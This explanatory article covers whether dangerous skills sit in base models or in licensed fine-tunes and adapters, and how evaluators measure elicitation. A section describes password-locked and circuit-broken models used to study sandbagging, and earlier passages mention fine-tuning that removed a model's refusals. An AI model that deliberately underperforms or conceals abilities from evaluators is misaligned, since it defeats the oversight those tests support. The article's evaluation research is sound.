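# Latent Capabilities in Base Models and Skills Added by Fine-Tunes and Adapters

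## What are base models, fine-tunes and adapters, and why does it matter where a skill sits?

A base model is a general AI model. A fine-tune is a base model that someone has trained further for a narrower purpose, and an adapter is a small set of extra numbers that does the same job while leaving the base model unchanged. Companies can offer either one as a product separate from the base model. A developer or government worried about a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computer networks or working with pathogens, might therefore sell the fine-tune or adapter under licence to vetted customers and leave the base model open to everyone. The licence guards the skill if the skill is in the fine-tune or adapter, but it protects much less than it seems to if the base model already has the skill in a form that ordinary use does not show.

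Where a skill sits matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developers cannot recall these models after release, and users can remove their safeguards more easily than those of a model offered only through a company's own service. A developer who publishes a base model, wrongly believing that the dangerous skill sits in a fine-tune or adapter, therefore cannot undo the release.

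### Weights and training

A language model is a neural network, made of many simple processing units arranged in layers and connected to each other. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, or parameter. For practical purposes the weights are the model, so anyone who copies them has the model. During training, when the model gets an example wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nobody writes a skill in by hand, and no part of the finished file is labeled "chemistry" or "French", so finding out where a skill sits takes experiments.

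Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. The developer trains the model on an enormous body of text to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before. Today's leading models have more than a trillion parameters and train on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the American AI company Thinking Machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is the base model. Unless the developer keeps chemistry textbooks or security researchers' write-ups out of the training data, the model has to learn some chemistry or hacking to predict them well, whether or not anyone wants it to.

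A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers get it to do so through post-training, which has two main methods.

Supervised fine-tuning works by imitation. The developer collects prompts x together with good responses y, and adjusts the weights θ to minimise

L(θ) = −E[log p_θ(y | x)]

where p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to response y after prompt x, and E is the average over the examples. The loss falls as the example responses become more probable.

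Reinforcement learning works by rewarding results. The model writes its own responses, and a score R(x, y) marks each one. The score may come from human preferences, or from an automatic check of whether a sum is right or a program runs. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. Many developers also charge the model for drifting away from where it started, so that the quantity they maximise is

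E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(q ‖ p₀)

Here p₀ is the base model's distribution over responses, q is the distribution after training, KL is a standard measure of how far q has moved from p₀, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The best q under this objective is the base model's probability for each response multiplied by exp(R/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose, for example, that the base model produces one correct solution to a problem for every thousand wrong ones, a correct solution earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1. The odds of a correct solution increase by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, from a thousand to one against to about twenty-two to one in favour. The success rate rises from 0.1% to roughly 96%. To a user, the model seems to have acquired a skill, but the base model could already write every one of those correct solutions. A response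 that starts with zero probability stays at zero, and in practice a model that never produces a rewarded answer gets no signal to learn from.

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) argue that knowing whether a model was trained by supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning isn't enough to tell whether the training brought out an existing capability or created a new one. Supervised examples may come from a stronger model or from a long search with tools, and so teach behaviour that the trained model would never have produced by itself. Reinforcement learning under a heavy penalty may only shift probabilities among responses the base model could already produce, as in the calculation above, but it may lead to new behaviour if the model can explore with tools and outside feedback. The distinction depends on where the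 candidate responses came from and whether the base model could already reach them.

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning differ in how much information they add to the weights. A supervised example gives the model a token to copy at every step, whereas Thinking Machines estimate that the common form of reinforcement learning yields about one bit of information per attempt, however long the attempt is. This helps explain how Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, could improve a model's performance in school mathematics by training 13 numbers.

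### How an adapter works

Ordinary fine-tuning changes all the weights and leaves the developer with a second model as large as the first. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a much cheaper way, low-rank adaptation, which has since become the commonest kind of adapter. Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes each matrix W that it touches and adds a correction:

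W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Only A and B change in training. If W takes in a list of 4,096 numbers and outputs another list of 4,096, then at rank r = 8 the matrix A reduces the input to 8 numbers and B expands those 8 back to 4,096. The model adds the result to W's output. The constant α sets the strength of this correction, and dividing by r means developers don't have to retune the training whenever they try a different rank. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model when training begins.

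The saving comes from that narrow middle. The number of trained values is r × (inputs + outputs), as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out with the same example sizes: 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536. The full matrix has 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million. The adapter therefore trains one number for every 256 in the original. The price is that all the corrections to this matrix's output, whatever the input, lie along just 8 directions out of 4,096. Hu and colleagues suspected that adapting a model to a task needs only a few such directions, and in GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough. (How much information fits into so small a space is a separate matter, and small does not mean empty.)

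An adapter is useless without its base model, because B and A hold corrections to the output of one particular W. This dependence also lets a single server hold many adapters at once, since every customer's request passes through the same W, and that step takes most of the computation. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *S-LoRA*, built a system that runs the base model's computation for a whole batch of requests together and then adds each customer's small correction separately. It keeps the adapters in the machine's ordinary memory and moves one onto the graphics chip when a request needs it, which allows thousands of adapters to share one base model. Sharing the base model also saves storage. Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 would take about 354 gigabytes as one base model plus a hundred adapters, against 35 terabytes as separate full copies. *LoRA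 Land* (2024) describes a public demonstration in which 25 specialised versions of one 7-billion-parameter model served thousands of users from a single chip.

Adapters vary in size. The smallest that Hu and colleagues made for GPT-3 was about 0.01% of the model's size, while *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) gives around 1% as the usual figure. A developer can also permanently add BA to W, which produces an ordinary full-sized model with no visible trace of the adapter. So a company that offers a "specialist model" and one that offers an adapter may be selling the same change, and the question of where the skill sits applies to both.

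### Willingness, access and content

When a base model fails at a dangerous task but succeeds with an add-on, the add-on may have changed any of three things. Most confusion about licensed add-ons comes from failing to distinguish them.

An add-on may change whether a model complies with a request without changing what the model can do. Most developers use the methods described above to train their models to refuse certain requests, but a model that refuses may still be able to comply. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested this at OpenAI on gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, before its release. They ran further reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. Such an add-on supplies no skill, though a customer who had seen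 only the refusals might think it did.

At least one licensed specialist model is largely of this kind. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a version of GPT-5.5, then the company's newest general model, for vetted defenders of critical infrastructure, who faced stronger identity checks than other users. OpenAI wrote that it had "primarily trained" this version "to be more permissive on security-related tasks" and did not intend the first preview to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The company also offered a level of access between the two, at which approved users get GPT-5.5 with looser filters on their requests. Whether a request gets answered can therefore depend on software around the model as well as on the weights, and someone who runs downloaded weights on their own machine can leave that software out.

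The add-on may instead have changed access, making dependable a skill that the model already had but showed rarely, or only in answer to the right prompt. Such a skill is usually called a latent capability, and bringing it out is called elicitation. The calculation about the one-in-a-thousand solution was an example. It is hard to decide what counts as having a skill, because a language model gives some probability, however small, to practically every possible string of text. In that sense any base model "can" write out any weapon design, so the sense is too broad to be useful. Li and Liu therefore use a narrower boundary, accessible support, which is the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce with a limited budget for sampling, search and further training. The boundary depends on the budget, so a state may be able to elicit a skill that a hobbyist never could. A claim that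 a model lacks a skill is therefore incomplete unless it includes how much effort went into looking.

The add-on may instead have taught the model new content, meaning knowledge or ability that the weights did not support before. A hospital that trains a general model on a large private archive of X-ray images, or a laboratory that trains one on its unpublished procedures, would expect to add such content because the material was never in the pretraining data.

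Real add-ons can both expose skills a model already has and add new ones. Wallace and colleagues removed refusals from gpt-oss and also trained it on biology, and they attributed the resulting gains partly to the end of refusals and partly to greater skill. Comparing scores from before and after cannot separate the two effects. That requires at least a third score, from a version of the model that no longer refuses but has had no training in the subject.

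### Key or container

There are two competing views of what fine-tunes and adapters do. In the first, pretraining supplies practically everything a model knows and can do, and later training unlocks it. Researchers call a strong form of this view the superficial alignment hypothesis, and some experiments support it. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) looked for the shortest program that would bring a base model up to a given score on a task. On a test of school mathematics, none of the three base models they tried scored above 29.6% unaided, but a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the largest of them to 72.2%. That is only a few lines of text, far too little to hold a course in arithmetic, so nearly all of the ability must already have been in the model. In Interconnects' *Elicitation,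 the simplest way to understand post-training*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert compares post-training to the work of a Formula 1 team, which begins the year with a chassis and an engine and then finds most of its speed during the season by improving everything around them. He thinks post-training draws on what the base model already has, but he does not consider the improvements superficial.

In the other picture, the add-on is a container for new skills. Defenders of this view point out that performance on many tasks keeps rising as developers add fine-tuning data, well beyond the handful of examples that should be enough to unlock an existing skill. One mathematics project was still improving at 14.3 million training examples, although Lambert replies that most of the improvement came early. The half-kilobyte result doesn't settle the question either. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found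 that getting the best scores out of base models often took megabytes or even gigabytes, and they decline to name a size below which an adaptation counts as superficial. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, seems to fit both pictures. The stronger model has something to pass on, but researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples, which fits the key picture at least as well. Lambert, who favours elicitation, accepts that post-training can teach new skills and says the hardest part is knowing when a skill is entirely new.

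If a dangerous add-on only unlocks a skill the base model already has, restricting access to the add-on leaves the skill in the base model, where anyone who holds the weights can try to build another add-on that unlocks it. Custody (control over who may hold or run the weights) would then have to extend to the base model. If the add-on contains the skill, custody of the add-on, and of the data and methods used to make it, could protect the skill while the base model circulates freely.

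## How can one tell a hidden skill from a newly taught one?

A test score does not show whether an add-on unlocked a skill or supplied it. Suppose two base models both score zero on a hundred written chemistry questions. Model A learned the chemistry in pretraining but tends to respond to a question with more questions, as though completing an exam paper. Model B has never seen any chemistry. A developer fine-tunes both on the same 5,000 worked answers, and both then score 70. The two models' scores match before and after fine-tuning, even though only the original Model A gives anyone who downloads it the chemistry. Multiple-choice tests have the same problem. With four options, a model that has the knowledge but mishandles the format may score about 25%, as may a model that guesses. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) makes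 the general point that a latent capability and an absent one can start from the same score, and that more training data can then improve either.

The evidence has to come from the base model's rare successes, how little training the skill needs, or how much information the training added to the weights.

### Repeated attempts

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so a model that fails a problem once may solve it on the fiftieth try. The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nobody knows p in advance, so an evaluator collects n attempts (at least k of them), counts the c correct ones, and computes

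pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct answer.

Suppose a model attempts one problem ten times and gets it right twice. For k = 3, there are 120 ways to choose three of the ten attempts, and 56 of those groups contain only wrong answers. So pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%, while pass@1 is 20%. (Putting the observed 20% into the simpler formula gives 49%, but that method underestimates pass@3 on average.) The evaluator repeats this for every problem in the test and averages the results.

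A base model with a low pass@1 and a high pass@100 can already write correct solutions, and later training may only make it do so more reliably. Much of the dispute over what reinforcement learning adds to a base model concerns pass@k curves.

Guessing can produce the same pattern. On a four-option question, a model that picks at random has a pass@16 of 99%. Numerical answers are harder to guess, but if the answer must be a whole number from 0 to 999, a model guessing at random still has a 63% chance of being right at least once in a thousand attempts. Evaluators can reduce the problem by requiring an answer that is hard to guess, such as a full proof or a working program, or by reading the reasoning that led to the correct answers.

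Too few attempts can mislead in the other direction, by making a hidden skill look absent. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 attempts will all fail. A thousand straight failures rule out only success rates above roughly 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Much lower rates can still matter. In the previous section's idealised calculation, reinforcement learning multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 22,000, which would raise a success rate of one in 10,000 to 69%.

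Repeated sampling also requires a way to recognise correct answers. A computer can easily check whether a program runs, but grading a thousand proposed laboratory procedures takes experts and perhaps experiments. The attempts also show only what the model does by default. A model with refusal training might decline all thousand times, which would make its pass@1000 zero even if its weights support the skill.

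### How little training is enough

If a skill is already in the weights, a small nudge should bring it out, whereas teaching it should take a lot of material. In 2025 Donoway and others turned this idea into a measurement in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*. They froze almost all of a pretrained model and trained only a handful of its parameters, chosen at random. They then compared the result with full fine-tuning, using the share of the performance gap that the small change recovered:

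gap recovered = (score after the small change − base score) / (score after full fine-tuning − base score)

If the base model scores 20%, full fine-tuning raises the score to 60%, and the small change raises it to 40%, then the small change has recovered half the gap.

Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The relationship between the number of trained parameters and the gap recovered fit a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off near the full fine-tune's score. The pattern held across task formats, subjects, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer.

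At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can store at most 200 bytes, which is less than the half-kilobyte program in the previous section. Nobody picked them for any connection to the task, either. They therefore probably steered the model towards something already in the frozen weights. The figures are upper bounds, since a better choice of parameters might have worked with fewer.

Giving several base models the same small amount of training provides another kind of evidence. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, on 29 worked solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model. The 32-billion-parameter version recovered substantial reasoning performance, but the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters made small gains or got worse. Because the training was the same, the difference must lie largely in what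 the models had before. The small models' failures are harder to interpret, because these models may have lacked the skill or had a weaker form of it that long solutions in another model's style did not bring out.

The gap may overstate the difference in skill. A base model often scores badly because nothing in the prompt tells it what sort of answer to give. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* reports an experiment that isolates this effect by putting a few example questions with randomly chosen answers in the prompt. These examples could show the model what an answer looks like, but not which answers are right. They still recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between accuracy with no examples and accuracy with many correctly answered ones. The base models were Llama 3.1 8B, on school mathematics, and Llama 3.1 70B, on three other datasets. The researchers warn that such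 simple methods do much worse in more realistic settings. Even so, when 50 parameters recover half of a gap, the evaluator needs to find out how much of that half comes from the model learning to answer with a letter.

The amount of training can also mislead when a model lacks very little. An add-on's small size is good evidence that it doesn't contain a broad skill, but it could still contain a decisive detail. For example, a base model might have nearly all the knowledge needed for a dangerous procedure and be missing only one temperature or ingredient. An add-on of a few dozen bytes could supply that fact. Judged by size alone, it would seem only to elicit what the model already knew, even though it added the one fact worth guarding.

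The gap also depends on the full fine-tune. If the developer's data is poor, even full fine-tuning may fall far short of what the weights can support, and recovering 95% of a small improvement is weak evidence about what else the model can do.

### How much information the training put in

Counting parameters or examples is a crude way to measure how much a model learned, since a parameter may store almost nothing and an example may repeat what the model already predicts. Excess description length, or EDL, counts bits instead. Donoway and colleagues define it by adding up, over the n training examples, how much worse the model did on each example when it first met it than the finished model does on new examples:

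EDL = Σᵢ (loss on example i before the update − final test loss)

The loss in bits is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Guessing evenly among four options gives a loss of 2 bits, and assigning the right answer a probability of 87% gives a loss of 0.2 bits.

Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with two people, Alice and Bob, who hold identical copies of a base model. Alice wants Bob to have her fine-tuned version but doesn't want to send billions of weights. Bob already has the training questions, so she sends only the answers, in a code based on the model's own predictions. The higher the probability the model gives an answer, the fewer bits it takes to send. After each answer, both train their copies on it in the same way, so the copies stay identical. The total number of bits Alice sends is the sum of the losses. Even the finished model can't predict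 every answer, so the formula subtracts the bits it would still need. The remainder is information that has gone into the weights and helps with questions the model has not seen.

In an invented example, a model is trained on four-option questions. Its losses on the first five examples are 2, 1.5, 1, 0.6 and 0.3 bits, and every later loss is 0.2, the same as the final test loss. Subtracting 0.2 from each loss leaves excesses of 1.8, 1.3, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, which add up to an EDL of 4.4 bits. That is enough information to pick one option out of about 21. A second model also starts at 2 bits, but its loss falls in a straight line to 0.2 over 1,000 examples. Its average excess is 0.9 bits, so its EDL is about 900 bits. Both models start by guessing and end equally accurate, but the second absorbs about 200 times as much information.

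Donoway and colleagues explain that a few bits can produce a large improvement by selecting an ability the model already has, without having to describe it. They use the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all reasonable replies. A model that can do arithmetic may be uncertain only about which of these the user wants. One example settles this and improves every later answer.

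Teaching behaves differently as the dataset grows, as a simplified model of learning in the same paper shows. Suppose a task consists of K separate concepts, a model must see each one at least once, and knowing a concept lowers the loss on its questions by Δ bits. If the examples arrive at random, the expected EDL per example after n of them is approximately

(KΔ/n) · [1 − (1 + n/K)e^(−n/K)]

With 100 concepts, EDL per example is about 0.05Δ after 10 examples, peaks at 0.30Δ at around 179, and falls to 0.10Δ by 1,000. At first, each extra example makes the whole dataset more useful because the finished model covers more of the test. Once the training examples have covered nearly all the concepts, extra ones mostly repeat what the model has learned. For a latent skill, EDL per example falls from the start because the first few examples bring out most of the skill.

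Donoway and colleagues report that both patterns appeared in companion experiments on arithmetic and reasoning tasks, using Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. When the researchers shuffled the training answers at random, EDL fell to nearly zero, as it should, because memorising shuffled answers doesn't help a model predict new ones. EDL therefore doesn't simply measure how long or hard a model was trained.

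*Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper, measured EDL across several model families and sizes, on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large part of a model's maximum performance. Teaching a model to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. The paper also reports controlled experiments showing that prior relevant knowledge causes this difference.

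Donoway and colleagues summarise one such test of cause. The researchers first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator, and then measured how much information the target task required. Because of the earlier training, the model needed only elicitation for a task it would otherwise have had to learn, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The experiment is persuasive because the researchers had taught the skill themselves, so they did not have to infer its presence from the EDL curve.

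EDL can also roughly indicate when an adapter is too small for its task. In the companion experiments, adapters performed worse than full fine-tuning once they had to absorb more than about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for elicitation, or more than about 1 bit per parameter for teaching. At 1 bit each, the 65,536 parameters in the previous section's example adapter could absorb about 8 kilobytes, and a real model has many such matrices. Donoway and colleagues present these thresholds as observations that still lack a theoretical explanation.

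The measure depends on the training method. If the learning rate is too low, the early losses stay high for longer, and the EDL of a latent skill may grow until it resembles that of a taught one. Format can also distort the curve. A model that must learn to write "The answer is X" absorbs useful information from its first few examples before it has learned anything about the subject, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer. Their analysis covers only supervised fine-tuning and would need further work to apply to reinforcement learning.

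Averaging may be EDL's most serious weakness for dangerous skills, because it weights each piece of learning by how often it is needed on the test. A new rule that saves 2 bits on 1% of the questions adds only 0.02 bits per example to the expected improvement. A model could learn one critical step in making a pathogen more dangerous, and its EDL on a broad biology test would barely change. To detect that step, the evaluator would have to assemble the dangerous material and concentrate the test on it.

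A low EDL is also ambiguous by itself, since a model that learned nothing has an EDL near zero too. It points to elicitation only when the model also improved a lot. A high EDL is weaker evidence that the skill was missing, because it measures what one training method needed, and a better method might have needed far less.

### Hiding a skill on purpose

Researchers can test an elicitation method on a model in which they have hidden a skill themselves. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) did this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, using models of about 7 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading ones. They fine-tuned each model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. Without the password, for instance, the coding model wrote programs like those of Pythia-1B, a 1-billion-parameter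 model. The researchers then tried to recover the skill without using the password. The model's score with the password showed how much there was to recover.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving competition mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, required a few hundred demonstrations. The paper suggests that a whole program gives the model more to learn from than a single-letter answer does, and is harder to memorise.

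When the researchers had locked a model on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations in one subject could also unlock the other, even if each had its own password. Demonstrations in a subject they had never locked did not help much. Evaluators may therefore not need examples of the most dangerous task itself, but they do seem to need examples of something hidden in the same way.

Poor demonstrations recovered much less of the hidden skill. When the researchers used answers from Llama 7B, an older, weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed well below their own scores with the password, however many examples they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens some real safety tests. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for skills related to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by fine-tuning it on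 demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If the new model's hidden ability exceeded the earlier model's, the test could have missed the difference.

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning without demonstrations, rewarding only correct answers. In one version, the model wrote 640 solutions, the researchers trained it on the best 64, and they repeated the cycle 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in explaining errors in code. It did poorly in mathematics when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at the problems that the imitation rarely produced a correct solution to reward. The mathematical skill was still in the weights, and the password would have revealed it. Repeated sampling without the password would have had the same problem.

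In such experiments, the lock is itself a fine-tune, so a little more fine-tuning might easily undo it. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore built tiny models, of 18 million parameters, that learned from the start of training to hide a skill. The skill was applying a series of simple functions to a row of numbers. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data as unlocking models locked by fine-tuning, but the total was still small.

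Later researchers made password locks stronger. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) introduced "circuit-broken" models, in which training changes both the model's internal activity and its answers when the password is absent, and compared several ways of recovering the hidden skill. On multiple-choice questions, well-designed prompts recovered it from both ordinary password-locked models and circuit-broken ones, while steering (adding a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity as it runs) did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning unlocked the circuit-broken model, so an evaluator limited to prompts would have concluded that it couldn't program. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also uses a circuit-broken model.

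A deliberately hidden skill may nonetheless be easier to find than a naturally latent one. Greenblatt and colleagues had specifically trained their models to perform well with the password, so a polished version of the skill was sitting in the weights, ready for use. A skill picked up in passing during pretraining may be scattered or half-formed. The locks also followed a simple rule, whereas a real model may underperform for reasons that depend on the context in complicated ways. And even the weak answers were imitations of good ones, which gave reinforcement learning something to build on that a real model may not offer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) adds that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals they have developed or reasoning they carry out during the test. (Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance.)

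Some natural skills may also be easier to elicit than locked ones, because circuit breaking works to keep a skill hidden and nothing in ordinary pretraining does. Success on a locked model shows that a method can work, but not how likely the method is to find an unknown skill in a real model.

### What a failed search can establish

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the capability itself. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary is not. On this definition, one success is enough to show that a model has a capability, but failures can't rule it out, because an untried prompt might work. The same asymmetry applies to fine-tuning, and to tests of models from which a developer has tried to remove a skill.

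Failing to elicit a skill is some evidence that the model lacks it, and evaluators can strengthen that evidence in two ways. They can run the same procedure on a similar model with a known hidden skill. If the procedure recovers that skill but finds nothing in the model being tested, the failure is informative. If it misses the known skill too, the failure is almost no evidence. Evaluators can also compare the model being tested with one that has never seen the subject. If both need the same large amount of training to reach the same level, the tested model probably had little hidden skill to unlock. This comparison is expensive because someone has to build the second model, and it covers only the training methods that the evaluators tried.

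A failed search therefore shows only that the skill wasn't found with that amount of effort. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can search again whenever methods improve and withdraw access if it finds the skill. A developer that publishes the weights has to rely on the search it did before release.

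## How much can a small fine-tune add to what the base model could already do?

A fine-tune cannot add more information to a model than its trained parameters can store. Most adapters have so many parameters that this limit can't show whether they taught the model a skill or drew on one it already had. But researchers have trained a few adapters so small that the limit alone nearly rules out teaching.

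### What 26 bytes can do

Ordinary LoRA has a minimum size, because the matrices A and B must be as long as the lists of numbers that W takes in and puts out. Even at rank 1, that comes to about 3 million trained numbers for an 8-billion-parameter model. Morris and colleagues got below this minimum with a method they call TinyLoRA, which borrows its directions from the base model. It finds the two directions along which each frozen matrix W acts most strongly, and trains only a few numbers that control how to recombine them:

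W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from W, and the P's are small, fixed random matrices. Training changes only the v's. All the matrices in the model can share the same v's, so the adapter can be as small as a single trained number.

Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Alibaba's instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The model's accuracy was 76% before this training. Training one parameter added about 4 points, training 13 raised accuracy to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%.

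At two bytes each, 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. As plain text, the sentence "Show your working in full." is the same size. A list of the 45 products from 1 × 1 to 9 × 9 needs about 285 bits. A cleverer encoding could be shorter, but the base model would have to decode it. GSM8K also requires a model to understand a paragraph of English and work out which sums to do. Nearly all of that ability must have been in the base model. Morris and colleagues suggest that the weights already store the knowledge and that only the style of the answers has to change. In particular, a few numbers may be enough to make the model write longer answers, which helps a great deal in mathematics.

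Part of the 15-point gain may have little to do with mathematics. In another table in the same paper, the same model starts at 88.2% on GSM8K and reaches 91.8% with 13 numbers, a gain of only 3.6 points. The 88.2% comes from a different research group's tests. The starting scores probably differ because the two groups worded the prompt or picked out the final answer differently. If so, much of the larger gain came from the model learning to present its answers properly.

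Harder tests give a better idea of what the 13 numbers did. Averaged over six sets of mathematics problems, including GSM8K, the model went from 40.3% to 50.1%, while full fine-tuning took it to 55.2%. Thirteen numbers therefore supplied about two-thirds of the improvement, and 196 numbers supplied 87% of it. (These starting scores also come from the other group, so the same doubt applies.)

Qwen models may also have seen similar problems in pretraining. Thinking Machines ran their main reinforcement learning experiments on Llama because Qwen's technical reports describe pretraining data that improves mathematical performance. Llama models responded less to TinyLoRA. They barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters, and needed about 500, or one kilobyte, to reach 85% on GSM8K. The conclusion still holds at that size, but the most dramatic figures are probably due partly to Qwen's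 training data.

Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5% of their best performance. Morris and colleagues expect that, if this trend continues, a handful of trained parameters could adapt a trillion-parameter model to many tasks. They tested only mathematics, though, and say the result may not carry over to science or writing.

Supervised fine-tuning did much worse at these sizes. The same Qwen model, trained on written solutions, reached 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues think this is because a written solution mixes useful steps with incidental wording, and training doesn't separate the two, so the model has to learn both. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, and training reinforces what the correct ones have in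 common while the rest averages out. The size of an add-on therefore depends heavily on how its developer trained it, and a large file may hold mostly the phrasing of its training examples.

### How much an ordinary adapter can hold

Most adapters are vastly bigger than 26 bytes. Thinking Machines worked out whether reinforcement learning could even fill a small one. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, on about 10,000 competition mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At their estimate of one bit of information per attempt, the whole run provides

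10,000 × 32 × 1 bit = 320,000 bits

or 40 kilobytes. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters, and earlier research found that neural networks can store about 2 bits in each. The adapter therefore had room for nearly twenty times as much as the training could supply, and it learned just as well as full fine-tuning did.

The 320,000 bits are a maximum, because the training method compares the attempts at each problem with one another, and the model learns nothing from a problem it gets right or wrong in all 32 attempts. Even so, 320,000 bits is 40 kilobytes, which is about 1,500 times as much as 26 bytes and could hold a long chapter of text. The calculation explains why a small adapter is big enough for reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that the training added nothing new.

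Adapters run out of capacity when the supervised dataset is too large for their rank. Thinking Machines trained adapters with ranks from 1 to 512 on two large datasets, one of general instructions and one of worked reasoning. High-rank adapters matched full fine-tuning throughout. Low-rank adapters matched it at first but then fell behind, and those with the lowest ranks fell behind soonest. They kept learning after that point, but less efficiently.

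Thinking Machines estimates that memorising text takes at most about 1 bit per token, because a language model can already predict much of what comes next. At 2 bits per parameter, a rank-1 adapter could memorise about 6 million tokens, or a few dozen books. A rank-256 adapter for the same model has 700 million parameters, enough for 1.4 billion tokens. Real adapters will rarely come close to these rough limits, because the 2-bit figure comes from artificial data and very long training. But an adapter that is 1% of the size of its base model still has ample room for a specialist's reference books. Commercial adapters are usually too large for size alone to show that a skill came from the base model, since that inference works only for tiny adapters.

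### Does reinforcement learning create new abilities?

For larger add-ons, the main evidence comes from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If training only makes a model more reliable, the base model should match it given enough attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) reported this pattern. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models matched them at large k and sometimes did better. A trained model can do worse at large k because it concentrates on the solutions that earned rewards and produces rarer ones less often.

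In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. They gave the base model 64 attempts at each problem, and it solved all 29 at least once.

This result is less striking than it sounds because of how the researchers chose the problems. "Wrong before" meant that the base model failed a single attempt in which it always picked its most probable next token. With ordinary random sampling, it already solved these problems 23.5% of the time, so many of them were near misses. Even with 29 successes out of 29, up to about 10% of such problems could be beyond the base model, at 95% confidence.

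Du and colleagues then looked at what training had changed inside a related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Strict marking required the correct answer in the format that training had rewarded, while lenient marking accepted it in any form. A short period of training raised strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5%, but lenient accuracy only from 27.5% to 30.8%. On one problem, the base model correctly worked out that the answer was 7 but left off the required tags, and the trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and added them. The researchers produced the same effect without training, by artificially strengthening a few of the base model's internal patterns linked to arithmetic symbols, line breaks and new steps. This raised strict accuracy to 19.2%.

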